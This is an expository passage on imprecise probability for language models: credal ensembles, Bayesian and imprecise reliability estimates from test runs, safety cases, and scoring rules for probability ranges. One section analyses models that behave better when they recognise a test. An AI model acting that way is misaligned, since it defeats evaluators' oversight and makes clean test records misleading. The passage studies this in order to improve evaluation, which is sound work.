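The way an ensemble's members differ matters as well as their number. Chau and colleagues write in their lecture slides that "the source of disagreement gives the representation its meaning". In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) object that the members of most credal ensembles differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement mainly shows how sensitive training is to chance. They instead train members for different degrees of change between training and use, by varying how much each member's training concentrates on the examples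 with the largest losses. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) presents a method that avoids training an ensemble. As Chau and colleagues describe it, the method raises or lowers one network's score for a class until the network's relative likelihood falls to a chosen limit, which determines the width of the range.

In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) generated 100,000 stories with four language models and five sampling settings, and built credal sets from measures of the stories' diversity. They calculated that 39 to 72 percent of a model's variation came from the choice of sampling setting.

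Manchingal and colleagues did not compare their adapters, which differed in size and learning rate, with adapters that differed only in their random seeds or training samples. Their results therefore can't show how much of the ranges' width comes from the different sizes and learning rates. A developer who trained the adapters differently would get different ranges and a different share of answered questions, even with the same rule for when to answer.

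No way of training the adapters removes the mistakes they all inherit from the original model. The rule commits only when every adapter ranks the same answer first. On multiple-choice questions, 2 to 11 percent of its commitments were wrong, and in those cases all five adapters favoured the same wrong answer. Agreement can also come from training unrelated to facts. In a test, Gemma's adapters committed on 97 percent of harmful requests and 38 percent of harmless ones, because safety training had taught all of them to refuse.

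### Testing whether a credal set contains a calibrated predictor

It is more useful to test whether some weighted average of the ensemble's members is calibrated over many questions than whether the credal set contains the true distribution. Almost any hedged report on a factual question would fail the second test. For example, Interpol has only one headquarters, so the true distribution gives Lyon a probability of 1, but the ensemble's upper probability for Lyon is 0.6.

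Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for whether some weighted average of the ensemble members' predictions is calibrated, in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*. The weights may vary with the input, because different members may be better on different inputs.

1. On one part of the data, train a small network to choose the weights. Its loss combines a proper scoring rule with a penalty for miscalibration.
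2. On another part, compute the weighted predictions and their calibration error.
3. Draw artificial labels from those same predictions many times and compute the calibration error each time. This shows how much error luck alone would produce if the predictions were calibrated.
4. Reject the credal set if the real error is larger than 95 percent of the artificial ones.

They applied the test to twelve ensembles of image classifiers, using two measures of calibration error. Four ensembles passed with both measures, four failed with both, and four passed with only one. None passed with both measures on CIFAR-100. The convex set of several networks' predictions is therefore not guaranteed to contain a calibrated one.

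Jürgens and colleagues point out that a set can pass the test without containing the true distribution, although failing does show that the set misses it for some inputs. An assistant that attached "75 percent" to every answer would pass if 75 percent of its answers were right, and so would a vacuous credal set, so the evaluator also has to report how wide the ranges are. A developer could run the test on a language model's adapters, since it needs only their probabilities and the right answers.

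Credal sets can be checked directly when the true distribution is available, for example because many people have labelled the same ambiguous image. *probly* (2026) checks whether each credal set contains that distribution and measures how narrow the ranges are. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) uses conformal prediction to build sets that are guaranteed to contain the true distribution with high probability, but it needs calibration examples with known distributions, which are rare. Manchingal and colleagues' method has no such guarantee, and they suggest adding a conformal step in future work.

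### Random-set language models

A single network can also produce a credal set if it puts weight on sets of tokens, as in the theory of belief functions. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) adds outputs for 8,000 groups of similar tokens to a model's usual outputs for single tokens. In its example, a model has to complete "Joe likes to play". The model can put all its weight on the pair "baseball or basketball" if it has no evidence about which one Joe plays, or half its weight on each word if the evidence is that Joe likes both equally. The two reports differ in the same way as those for "kichwa" and the well-tested coin. The new outputs raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 83.2 to 89.6 percent for Llama 2 and by smaller amounts for two other models. When Mubashar and colleagues deliberately mismatched questions and passages, the average width for Llama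 2 on CoQA rose from 0.13 to 0.28. On OpenBookQA, it rose only from 0.00 to 0.02 when they replaced the answer options. There is reason for caution about these widths, because training rewards the network for matching its belief in each group to the probability that the next token belongs to the group. Such beliefs add up like ordinary probabilities and leave no weight on the pair itself, so a network that learned its target perfectly would report zero width however little data it had seen. An ensemble's width at least comes from actual differences between its models' outputs, but an ensemble takes several times as much computation to run.

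## Estimating a language model's reliability from test runs

Stated ranges and credal ensembles describe a model's uncertainty about one question at a time. A company deciding whether to deploy a model also needs to know how often it will fail over months of use, and usually has to estimate this from a limited number of test runs. For example, it may need to know how likely a model that has completed 300 test tasks without a failure is to complete the next 1,000 without one.

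### From 300 clean tests to 1,000 more

Assume for now that every task has the same unknown chance of failure. A Bayesian evaluator needs a prior for that chance, and the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which works like a record of imaginary tasks added to the real ones. The uniform prior, under which all failure rates are equally likely, amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After n real successes, the next task then succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of 1,000 more successes is the product of these factors, and nearly everything cancels:

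301/302 × 302/303 × … × 1300/1301 = 301/1301, or about 23 percent.

Raising 301/302 to the power of 1,000 gives 3.6 percent, which is too low because each further success also raises the estimate of the model's reliability.

Nothing in the data supports splitting the two imaginary tasks evenly. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a split can use all Beta priors of strength 2, meaning that *a* of the two imaginary tasks succeeded and 2 − *a* failed, with *a* anywhere between 0 and 2. The next task succeeds with probability (n + *a*)/(n + 2). As *a* approaches 2, every factor approaches 1, so the probability of 1,000 more successes approaches 100 percent. As *a* approaches 0, it approaches

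300/302 × 301/303 × … × 1299/1301 = (300 × 301)/(1300 × 1301), or about 5 percent.

The probability of the clean run therefore ranges from 5 to 100 percent. The same priors give the next task a failure probability between 0 and 0.7 percent (2/302). This difference is small for one task but compounds over a thousand.

A possibility distribution can express the range for the next task because that range starts at 0. Failure has a possibility of 0.007 and success has a possibility of 1. If the model had instead failed 2 of 98 tasks, the same priors would give a range of 2 to 4 percent. A possibility distribution would have to widen that to 0 to 4 percent, because it can't give a yes/no event both a lower bound above 0 and an upper bound below 1.

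The strength of 2 is also a choice, and it matters a great deal for long runs.

| Imaginary tasks | Probability that the next task fails | Probability of 1,000 more successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.3% | 23% to 100% |
| 2 | 0 to 0.7% | 5% to 100% |
| 4 | 0 to 1.3% | 0.3% to 100% |

The test results don't determine which row to use. Allowing every strength would keep the range for the next task at 0 to 100 percent however many tests the model passed, because a large enough strength can always outweigh the results. For example, 30,000 imaginary failures would outweigh 300 real successes. For the same reason, flipping an unknown coin doesn't narrow the range for the next flip if we start with the set of all possible biases. With the strength fixed at 2, the range for the next task is 0 to 100 percent before testing, but its width shrinks to 2/(n + 2) after n tests.

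An evaluator can also do without a prior. After 300 clean tests, the possibility that the failure rate is *p* or higher can be set to (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, the chance that a model with failure rate *p* would pass them all. This is a p-value, so it is valid, and it avoids the false confidence that a single prior can produce. A failure rate of 1 percent or more gets a possibility of 0.049, so an evaluator working at the 5 percent level can narrowly rule it out. But a model with a failure rate slightly below 1 percent, which the tests don't rule out, would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 1,000 more tasks without a failure. The set of priors gave a lower limit of 5 percent for that chance, so the limit depends heavily on the priors. Even with those priors, raising it to 90 percent would take about 18,500 clean tests.

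### Error bars on test scores

Evaluators often report a score without its uncertainty, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes as part of the status quo. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error, treating the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of *s*. A model that gets 285 of 300 questions right therefore scores 95 percent, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

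For 300 out of 300, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this flaw and shows that the intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, a standard formula that still works near 0 and 100 percent, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. After 300 clean tests, the upper end for the failure rate is about 1.3 percent with the Wilson interval and 1.2 percent with the Bayesian one. Both are intervals for the unknown failure rate at a stated level of confidence, whereas the range of 0 to 0.7 percent is for the probability that the next task fails.

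Related questions create another problem, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller adds the correlations within each group of related questions to the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this tripled the standard error, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, instead builds the groups into a Bayesian model. It estimates success rates for related tests together, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. This method, called partial pooling, matters most when a test has few questions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared such models with a method that resamples whole groups of results. The Bayesian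 estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

Luettgau and colleagues also explain why a score alone is a poor guide to whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. If a developer sets the threshold at 25 percent on a test of dangerous capabilities, a score of 24.9 percent should cause nearly as much concern as 25.1 percent. HiBayES reports a full probability distribution for the true rate, which shows how likely the rate is to exceed the threshold. But that distribution comes from one prior, so it doesn't show how much this probability would change under another reasonable prior.

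### How HIP-LLM combines tests, priors and use

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to sets of priors. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as software engineering does, as the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. For a language model, the period is a number of future tasks, and the environment is an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the tasks that users bring.

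1. Divide the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Test the model on each subdomain, starting a new session for every task.
2. For each domain, state a range for the expected success rate and a range for how similar the subdomains are likely to be. Give a range for the confidence in each judgment as well. Together these define a set of priors.
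3. Update every prior with the test results. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not those in other domains.
4. Average the subdomains according to the operational profile. For any success rate, report the lowest and highest probability that the model's true rate is below it. These limits form the posterior envelope.

In the paper's example of a prior, an assessor expects a success rate of 80 to 90 percent in reasoning, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 earlier tasks would justify. For a single subdomain, this means adding 30 to 100 imaginary tasks to the test results, with 80 to 90 percent of them counted as successes. If the model then succeeds at only 5 of 10 real tasks, the expected success rate ranges from 29/40 to 95/110, or 73 to 86 percent. The whole range is far above the observed 50 percent because the prior has much more weight than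 the data. After 500 successes in 1,000 tasks, the range is 51 to 54 percent. An evaluator who uses expert opinion to narrow the set of priors therefore needs to check that the opinion is compatible with the test results.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on coding and reasoning tasks. The coding tasks came from MBPP (basic Python problems) and DS-1000 (data-science problems). The reasoning tasks came from BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (reading questions from school exams). All four models got 42 to 49 percent of the coding tasks right and, with one exception, 82 to 91 percent of the reasoning tasks.

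The exception is GPT-4o's score of 55 percent on RACE-H. With the paper's weights, that score implies that GPT-4o succeeds at about 68 percent of all tasks, the lowest rate of the four models. This conflicts with the paper's description of GPT-4o as the second most reliable model, and with the 80 to 87 percent chance it gives all four of succeeding at the next task. The paper's ranking of the models is therefore unreliable, but its method doesn't depend on the ranking.

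The probability that a model completes every task in a run falls quickly as the run gets longer. A model with an 80 percent success rate per task has about an 11 percent chance of completing ten tasks in a row, and a model with an 87 percent success rate has about a 25 percent chance. The range of probabilities for a run without failures is widest at about six tasks and then narrows, because every prior in the set implies that a long run will almost certainly include a failure. A narrow range for a long run is therefore not evidence that the model is dependable.

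The paper also compared methods on 1,900 simulated tasks with a known overall success rate of 58.6 percent. Given the correct operational profile, the methods produced similar 90 percent intervals.

| Method | 90% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 54.9% to 60.6% |
| HiBayES | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM, widest interval over its priors | 54.5% to 61.0% |

HIP-LLM's interval is less than 1.5 percentage points wider than either of the others. With hundreds of tests per subdomain and many failures, almost any reasonable prior leads to the same answer. The set of priors matters much more when tests are few or failures are rare, as in the example of 300 tests without a failure. The paper also reports the comparison with ten times as many tasks, but two of HIP-LLM's three results can't be right as printed, because their medians fall outside their 90 percent intervals.

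### When the tests don't match the use

The operational profile can affect the estimate more than the prior does. The table shows the success rate in reasoning, calculated from the paper's scores, for different shares of RACE-H tasks, with BoolQ tasks making up the rest.

| Share of RACE-H tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 87% |
| 52% | 87% | 72% |
| 90% | 85% | 59% |

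If an evaluator knew only that the share was between 10 and 90 percent, they could honestly report only a range of 59 to 87 percent for GPT-4o, however many tests it had taken. HIP-LLM allows a fixed profile or a probability distribution over profiles. A set of profiles would be a natural addition, for the same reasons that favour a set of priors.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, so they set the weights by the sizes of the data sets. This gave reasoning 85 percent of the total weight, which is convenient for an experiment but isn't based on what users ask for. They suggest that developers sort logged requests into categories, count the requests in each, and update the profile as new logs arrive.

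Evaluators can also use logs to find tasks that the tests left out. Suppose 5 percent of users' tasks are of an untested kind, and nothing is known about how the model handles them. The failure probability on those tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the upper limit on the failure probability of the next task rises from 0.7 percent to 0.95 × 0.7 + 5, or about 5.7 percent. More tests on the other kinds of task can't bring this limit below 5 percent.

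The strength of a clean record as evidence also depends on how reliably the grader detects failures. If the grader misses half of them, 300 passes rule out only failure rates above about 2 percent, rather than 1 percent. This matters in practice because many evaluators use language models as graders. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns against computing statistics from these graders' raw scores and offers corrections.

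### Agents and models that recognize a test

All these calculations treat tasks as independent. That is reasonable for separate questions in new sessions, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents that use tools or carry memory from one task to the next. An agent that writes a false note to itself may get every later task in the session wrong. Suppose that 300 tasks without a failure came from 30 sessions of ten tasks each, and that a session goes wrong either throughout or not at all. The evidence is then 30 sessions without a failure, and the probability that the next session fails ranges from 0 to 2/32, or about 6 percent.

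To study the effect of memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave a model about 300 BoolQ questions in one session without clearing the conversation. They represented the effect by raising the assumed success rate from 91.5 percent to 94 and 94.5 percent, and the envelopes shifted smoothly. But raising the success rate doesn't represent failures that occur together, so this result doesn't show that dependence between tasks is harmless.

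Agent tests are also expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. After 20 runs without a failure, the probability that the next run fails ranges from 0 to 2/22 (about 9 percent), even if the runs are independent.

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test is harder to assess, because every real task may then be of an untested kind. Suppose an evaluator who has seen the 300 clean results is 90 percent sure that the model behaves the same way in real use, and has no opinion about what it does otherwise. The upper limit for a failure on the next real task is then 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10.6 percent. A million clean tests would still leave it at about 10 percent, since a model that fails only outside tests would pass those too. To lower the limit further, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as monitoring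 of real use or tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

### Ranges in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence usually includes more than test results, and a set of priors can represent the rest without requiring a complete prior.

Suppose an agent manages files and fails if it deletes one without permission. The developer gives the agent read-only access and argues that deletion is impossible. An assessor is at least 90 percent confident in this argument but has no opinion about how often deletions would occur if the argument were wrong. The set of priors then contains every distribution that assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to a failure rate of exactly zero.

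The least favourable prior puts the other 0.1 on a single failure rate *p*. After 300 clean tests, the probability of 1,000 more clean tasks is

(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)¹³⁰⁰)/(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰).

If *p* were high, the tests would probably have exposed a failure, and if it were very low, the next 1,000 tasks would probably go well anyway. The worst case is in between, when *p* is about 0.15 percent, and the probability is then 95 percent.

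| Confidence that deletion is impossible | Probability of 1,000 more clean tasks |
|---|---|
| No opinion | 0 to 100% |
| At least 50% | 69% to 100% |
| At least 90% | 95% to 100% |
| At least 99% | 99.5% to 100% |

Most of this assurance comes from the argument about access. Without any tests, 90 percent confidence in that argument would give a lower limit of 90 percent, which would hold even if the agent behaved differently when tested. Adding 300 clean tests to those already run would raise the limit only from 95 to 96 percent. An assessor with limited time would therefore gain more by checking that the access controls work, provided the check could justify raising confidence in them to 99 percent.

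## Scoring and rewarding forecasts given as ranges

An assessor who reports a range in a safety case may be tempted to narrow it to please a client, or to widen it to avoid blame. The Brier score removes such temptations for single probabilities, because forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. Several researchers have proved that, under conditions that seem reasonable, no score does the same for ranges.

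A weather forecaster, for example, might believe the chance of rain tomorrow is between 60 and 80 percent and have no grounds for choosing a single number in that range.

### Two scores that fail

One way to score ranges is to penalize only those inconsistent with the outcomes. Höltgen counts a series of ranges as calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster gives a "60 to 80 percent" chance of rain on each of 100 days, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 60 to 80 of them. But "0 to 100 percent" always passes, so a forecaster paid for passing could report it every day.

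The obvious repair is a penalty on width. Suppose the outcome counts as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The forecaster pays the squared distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, plus a constant *c* times the width. If the chance of rain is *p* and the range runs from *l* to *u*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *u*)² + (1 − *p*)*l*² + *c*(*u* − *l*).

This is smallest when *l* = *c*/(2(1 − *p*)) and *u* = 1 − *c*/(2*p*). If *c* is above 2*p*(1 − *p*), the best report is instead the single number *p*. The table shows the best report for a forecaster who knows the chance of rain is exactly 70 percent.

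| *c* | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% |
| 0.1 | 17 to 93% |
| 0.3 | 50 to 79% |
| 0.42 or more | 70% |

This forecaster is sure of the chance, but does best by reporting a wide range if *c* is small. The evaluator's choice of *c* determines the width, and the forecaster's evidence does not affect it.

### One penalty for rain and one for a dry day

A scoring rule gives each forecast of tomorrow's rain two possible penalties, one if it rains and one if it stays dry. Under the Brier score, the penalty for "70 percent" is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. On a graph with the rain penalty on the horizontal axis and the dry penalty on the vertical axis, forecasts of a single probability form a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bends towards the origin. A score for ranges gives each range a point on the same graph. Here are four ways to score "60 to 80 percent".

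| Penalty for the range | Rain | Dry | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of its better end | 0.04 | 0.36 | below the curve |
| That of its midpoint | 0.09 | 0.49 | on the curve |
| The average of its two ends | 0.10 | 0.50 | above the curve |
| That of its worse end | 0.16 | 0.64 | above the curve |

If the point is below the curve, the range scores better than some single probability, whatever the weather turns out to be. Here it scores better than 70 percent, so even a forecaster who knew that the chance was 70 percent would report the range, and the score would no longer be proper for single probabilities. If the point is above the curve, some single probability scores better than the range, whatever the weather turns out to be. If the point is on the curve, the range gets the same score as a single probability. So if a score is proper for single probabilities, some single probability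 always does at least as well as the range.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, turns this into a theorem about rational belief. It has three assumptions:

- Among single probabilities, certainty in the truth gets the best accuracy score and certainty in a falsehood gets the worst. Small changes in probability make small changes in the score.
- The scores of ranges stay within the same two limits.
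- No coherent belief, precise or imprecise, is dominated, meaning that no other belief is more accurate in one outcome and at least as accurate in the other.

As the stated probability of rain rises from 0 to 1, its score on a rainy day passes through every value from the worst to the best, so some probability must score the same as the range. The two must also score the same on a dry day, because otherwise one would dominate the other. Since every range therefore has the same scores as some single probability, Schoenfield concludes that someone who cares only about accuracy can never be required to hold an imprecise belief.

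A defender of ranges could say that the accuracy of a range should itself be a set of numbers. Schoenfield's second proof allows this but covers only ranges centred on 50 percent, such as 5 to 95 percent for a coin of uncertain bias, so it doesn't apply to "60 to 80 percent". It also assumes that accuracy depends only on how confident someone is in each claim and which claim is true. The range then has the same accuracy for heads as for tails, and so does "50 percent". If either were more accurate than the other for heads, it would also be more accurate for tails and would dominate the other.

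### Six assumptions that conflict

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the forecaster's only best choice. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities and showed that no strictly proper score for them exists if the score must be a real number. The full paper followed in 2012, and its result assumes that the score varies continuously with the report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalize the theorem slightly and list six assumptions that cannot all be true:

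- A belief may be a range of probabilities.
- A number measures how inaccurate a belief is.
- That number depends only on the belief and on whether the claim is true.
- Similar ranges are similarly inaccurate.
- If a belief is rational, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
- A rational person regards only their own belief as rational.

The conflict appears when the range changes gradually from 60–80 to 60–90, then to 50–90, to 50–80 and back to 60–80. The penalty for rain also changes gradually and ends where it began, so two different ranges along the way must have the same penalty for rain. One of these ranges is also at least as accurate as the other on a dry day. By the fifth assumption, someone who holds the other range must regard this one as rational too, which contradicts the sixth.

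Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that dropping the requirement that the score change gradually would not help much, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. They instead weaken the last assumption, so that rational people regard their own belief as one of possibly several rational ones. They then prove that, under a few more conditions, a score must treat every range as if it were a single number inside that range. One of these conditions is that a range closer to the truth throughout gets a better score. The score could treat "60 to 80 percent" as 70 percent, and "0 to 100 percent" as 50 percent.

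A forecaster could then switch between "70 percent" and "60 to 80 percent" every day with no new evidence and no effect on the score. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, regard this as a defect of the standard approach. They develop an alternative under which, without new evidence, it can be rational to move from a range to a single number but never from a single number to a range.

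Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler are less troubled, because they think a range describes the quality of the evidence rather than the accuracy of the belief. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian's has better support. If they are right, a score based on one outcome cannot reward an honest range, because the outcome doesn't show how good the evidence behind the forecast was.

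### Announcing a random rule

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the problem to the forecaster's indecision. They first require the honest report to score at least as well on average as any other report, under every probability in the forecaster's range. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent. For a forecaster who knows nothing, "0 to 100 percent" must then score at least as well on average as "70 percent". For a forecaster who knows the chance, "70 percent" must score at least as well as "0 to 100 percent". The two reports must therefore have the same average score, so the forecaster who knows the chance does no better than the one who knows nothing. Singh and colleagues prove that any score meeting this requirement must be the same for every report.

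This requirement is very strict, since a forecaster with a range has no single expected score to maximize. Their solution is for the decision maker, who will use the forecast, to supply the missing rule:

1. The decision maker announces a probability distribution over rules for combining the ends of the range. In a simple case, the rule is a weight *w* on the upper end, and all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely.
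2. The forecaster reports a range from *l* to *u*.
3. The decision maker draws *w* at random and acts as if the chance of rain were (1 − *w*)*l* + *wu*.
4. The forecaster receives a share of the decision maker's payoff, plus a fixed fee if they have agreed one.

Suppose the decision maker's loss is the Brier penalty for the number acted on. The forecaster applies the same weight to their own beliefs, which gives a chance of rain of *x* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*. If the reported range gives the number *y*, the expected penalty for that weight is *x*(1 − *x*) + (*y* − *x*)². Averaged over all weights, the first part is 0.207 whatever the forecaster reports. The second part is

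(*a*² + *ab* + *b*²)/3,

where *a* and *b* are the errors in the lower and upper ends of the report. It is zero only if both ends are honest.

| Report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 60 to 80% | 0.207 |
| 70% | 0.210 |
| 50 to 90% | 0.210 |
| 60% | 0.220 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.300 |

The random draw is essential. If the decision maker announced a fixed weight of 0.5, only the midpoint would matter, and "70 percent" and "50 to 90 percent" would do as well as the honest range. Singh and colleagues found the same in a simulation with a belief of 40 to 60 percent. With a known weight of 0.5, the forecaster could report "50 percent" and do just as well. With a rule that considers only the worst case, some other ranges tied with the honest one. The honest range was the only best report when the weight was drawn at random.

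The mechanism also requires the best action to change whenever the probability does. If the decision maker carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50 percent, "60 to 80 percent" and "70 to 90 percent" always lead to the same action, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer reporting the range they believe. Singh and colleagues therefore require a single best action for each probability, and they use these actions in their proof to tell probabilities apart. Every weight must also have a chance of being drawn, and the forecaster must not learn the weight before reporting.

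The most demanding requirement is that forecasters judge their prospects by the rule that the decision maker draws. They have to expect a 60 percent chance of rain if the draw favours the lower end and an 80 percent chance if it favours the upper end, although the draw has no effect on the weather. A forecaster whose best guess is 70 percent whatever the draw expects a penalty of 0.210 for reporting "70 percent" and 0.213 for reporting "60 to 80 percent". The mechanism therefore rewards an honest range only if the forecaster is willing to let the decision maker choose within it.

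The philosopher Jason Konek defends imprecise reports. According to Singh and colleagues, he regards the lack of an ordinary proper score as a feature of imprecision itself, and has proposed a family of scores that depend on how cautious the forecaster is. A more cautious forecaster gives more weight to the worst expected result in the range and less to the best. For example, suppose the range for the chance of rain is 60 to 80 percent. The expected Brier penalty for reporting "70 percent" is 0.25 if the chance is 60 percent and 0.17 if it is 80 percent. A fully cautious forecaster counts the penalty as 0.25, and one who weighs the two equally counts it as 0.21.

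This gives some forecasters a reason to prefer ranges, but it doesn't provide a universal test of honesty. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* similarly argues that only some measures of accuracy, combined with only some decision rules, favour imprecision. Singh and colleagues add that their impossibility result applies to Konek's criterion if the forecaster knows the degree of caution in advance.

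### Calibrated ranges can score worse

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, assume a cautious user, who chooses the action whose worst expected loss over the reported range is lowest. The forecaster's score is the loss from that action. Fröhlich and Williamson judge the forecaster by the worst average loss over a set of possible environments. By this measure, an honest constant report never does worse than another, but it can tie. For example, with the Brier penalty, a cautious user acts on 60 percent whether the report is "60 to 80 percent" or "60 percent", so the two reports score the same.

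A single number can score as well as the honest range, but which number does so depends on the user's losses. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every other report, there is some loss function under which the honest range does strictly better. A range is therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know what decisions people will base on it.

For single probabilities, the forecast with the best expected score is also calibrated. Fröhlich and Williamson show that this is not always true for ranges. They compare calibration to fair insurance. The expected loss a forecast implies should equal the worst average loss its user will actually suffer, just as a fair premium covers an insurer's claims and no more. This should hold within groups of cases as well as overall.

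Suppose half of all mornings are cloudy and half are clear, and the forecaster doesn't know which of two climates applies.

| | Rain after a cloudy morning | Rain after a clear morning |
|---|---|---|
| First climate | 80% | 30% |
| Second climate | 60% | 0% |

A forecaster who says "80 percent" after cloudy mornings and "30 percent" after clear ones has an average Brier penalty of 0.185 in either climate. No forecast can do better in the first climate, so this is the lowest possible worst-case penalty. But "80 percent" implies an expected penalty of 0.16 after a cloudy morning, and in the second climate the average penalty after cloudy mornings is 0.28.

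The honest ranges are 60 to 80 percent and 0 to 30 percent. A cautious user acts on 60 percent after cloudy mornings and 30 percent after clear ones, and expects average penalties of at most 0.24 and 0.21. Both limits hold in either climate, and each is reached in one of them, so the ranges are calibrated. But the worst average penalty over all mornings is 0.205, higher than the single forecast's 0.185. The penalty is higher because the user of the ranges guards against the worst climate separately each morning, whereas with the single forecast a small loss on clear mornings offsets a large one on cloudy mornings.

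Fröhlich and Williamson prove that reporting the full set of probabilities for each kind of morning is always calibrated in this sense. A narrower set understates the loss for some loss functions, but a wider set never does, so the vacuous report is again safe.

They also compared the two goals on US census data by predicting whether a person has a job, with the 50 states as the possible environments. Their imprecise forecast was the set of predictions from 50 simple models, one for each state. On test data, its loss in the worst state was 5 to 21 percent higher than that of a single model trained for the same balance between false positives and false negatives. But the set almost never understated its losses, whereas the single models could understate theirs by a lot. A developer therefore has to decide whether low losses or reliable warnings about losses matter more.

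### Rewards for language models

Developers already train language models with a proper scoring rule, cross-entropy, which penalizes a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token. For a confidence that the model puts into words, they can build the Brier penalty into the reward. The penalty alone is not enough, because a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0 percent confidence and pay nothing. One solution is to give one point for a right answer and then subtract the penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward is

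*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model earns the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if the model reports 80 percent, and 0.60 if it reports 100 percent. An answer with a 60 percent chance earns at most 0.36 on average.

The incentive for honesty is fairly weak. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol was right 83 percent of the time with an average confidence of 98.5 percent. Under this reward, a model with that accuracy would earn 0.665 per question if it always stated 98.5 percent and 0.689 if it always stated 83 percent. The overconfident model could gain as much by raising its accuracy about 1.2 percentage points, so training might improve accuracy long before it corrected the overconfidence.

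No equally simple reward exists for ranges. Singh and colleagues leave the use of their score in machine learning to future work, and it would probably fail under ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours whatever gives the highest reward averaged over actual outcomes. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right 70 percent of the time. With the random weights described above, a model that reports "60 to 80 percent" for them gets an average penalty of 0.213, and one that reports "70 percent" gets 0.210. Training would therefore narrow the range towards a single number. The same would happen if the answers were right 60 percent of the time on half of the questions and 80 percent on the other half, and the model couldn't tell the halves apart.

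Fröhlich and Williamson avoid this averaging by training on the worst group of questions. But they show that if the loss is known, a single probability is often still the best report. For now, it is easier to reward a model for accurate single probabilities and get ranges another way, such as from disagreement within an ensemble.

### Grading by validity

An evaluator can also grade a forecaster's long-run record instead of trying to reward honesty on each forecast. Validity means that true claims rarely get a low possibility. It suits this kind of grading because the evaluator can check it without knowing the forecaster's beliefs. The tightest possibility distribution that covers the rain forecaster's beliefs gives rain a possibility of 1 and a dry day 0.4. If the forecaster reports this distribution every day, the reports are valid as long as no more than 40 percent of days are dry.

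The conversion removes the upper limit, as it did for the committee's range for the treaty date, so "60 to 80 percent" becomes "60 to 100 percent". If it rained on 98 of 100 days, Höltgen's criterion would reject the original range, but the possibility report would still pass.

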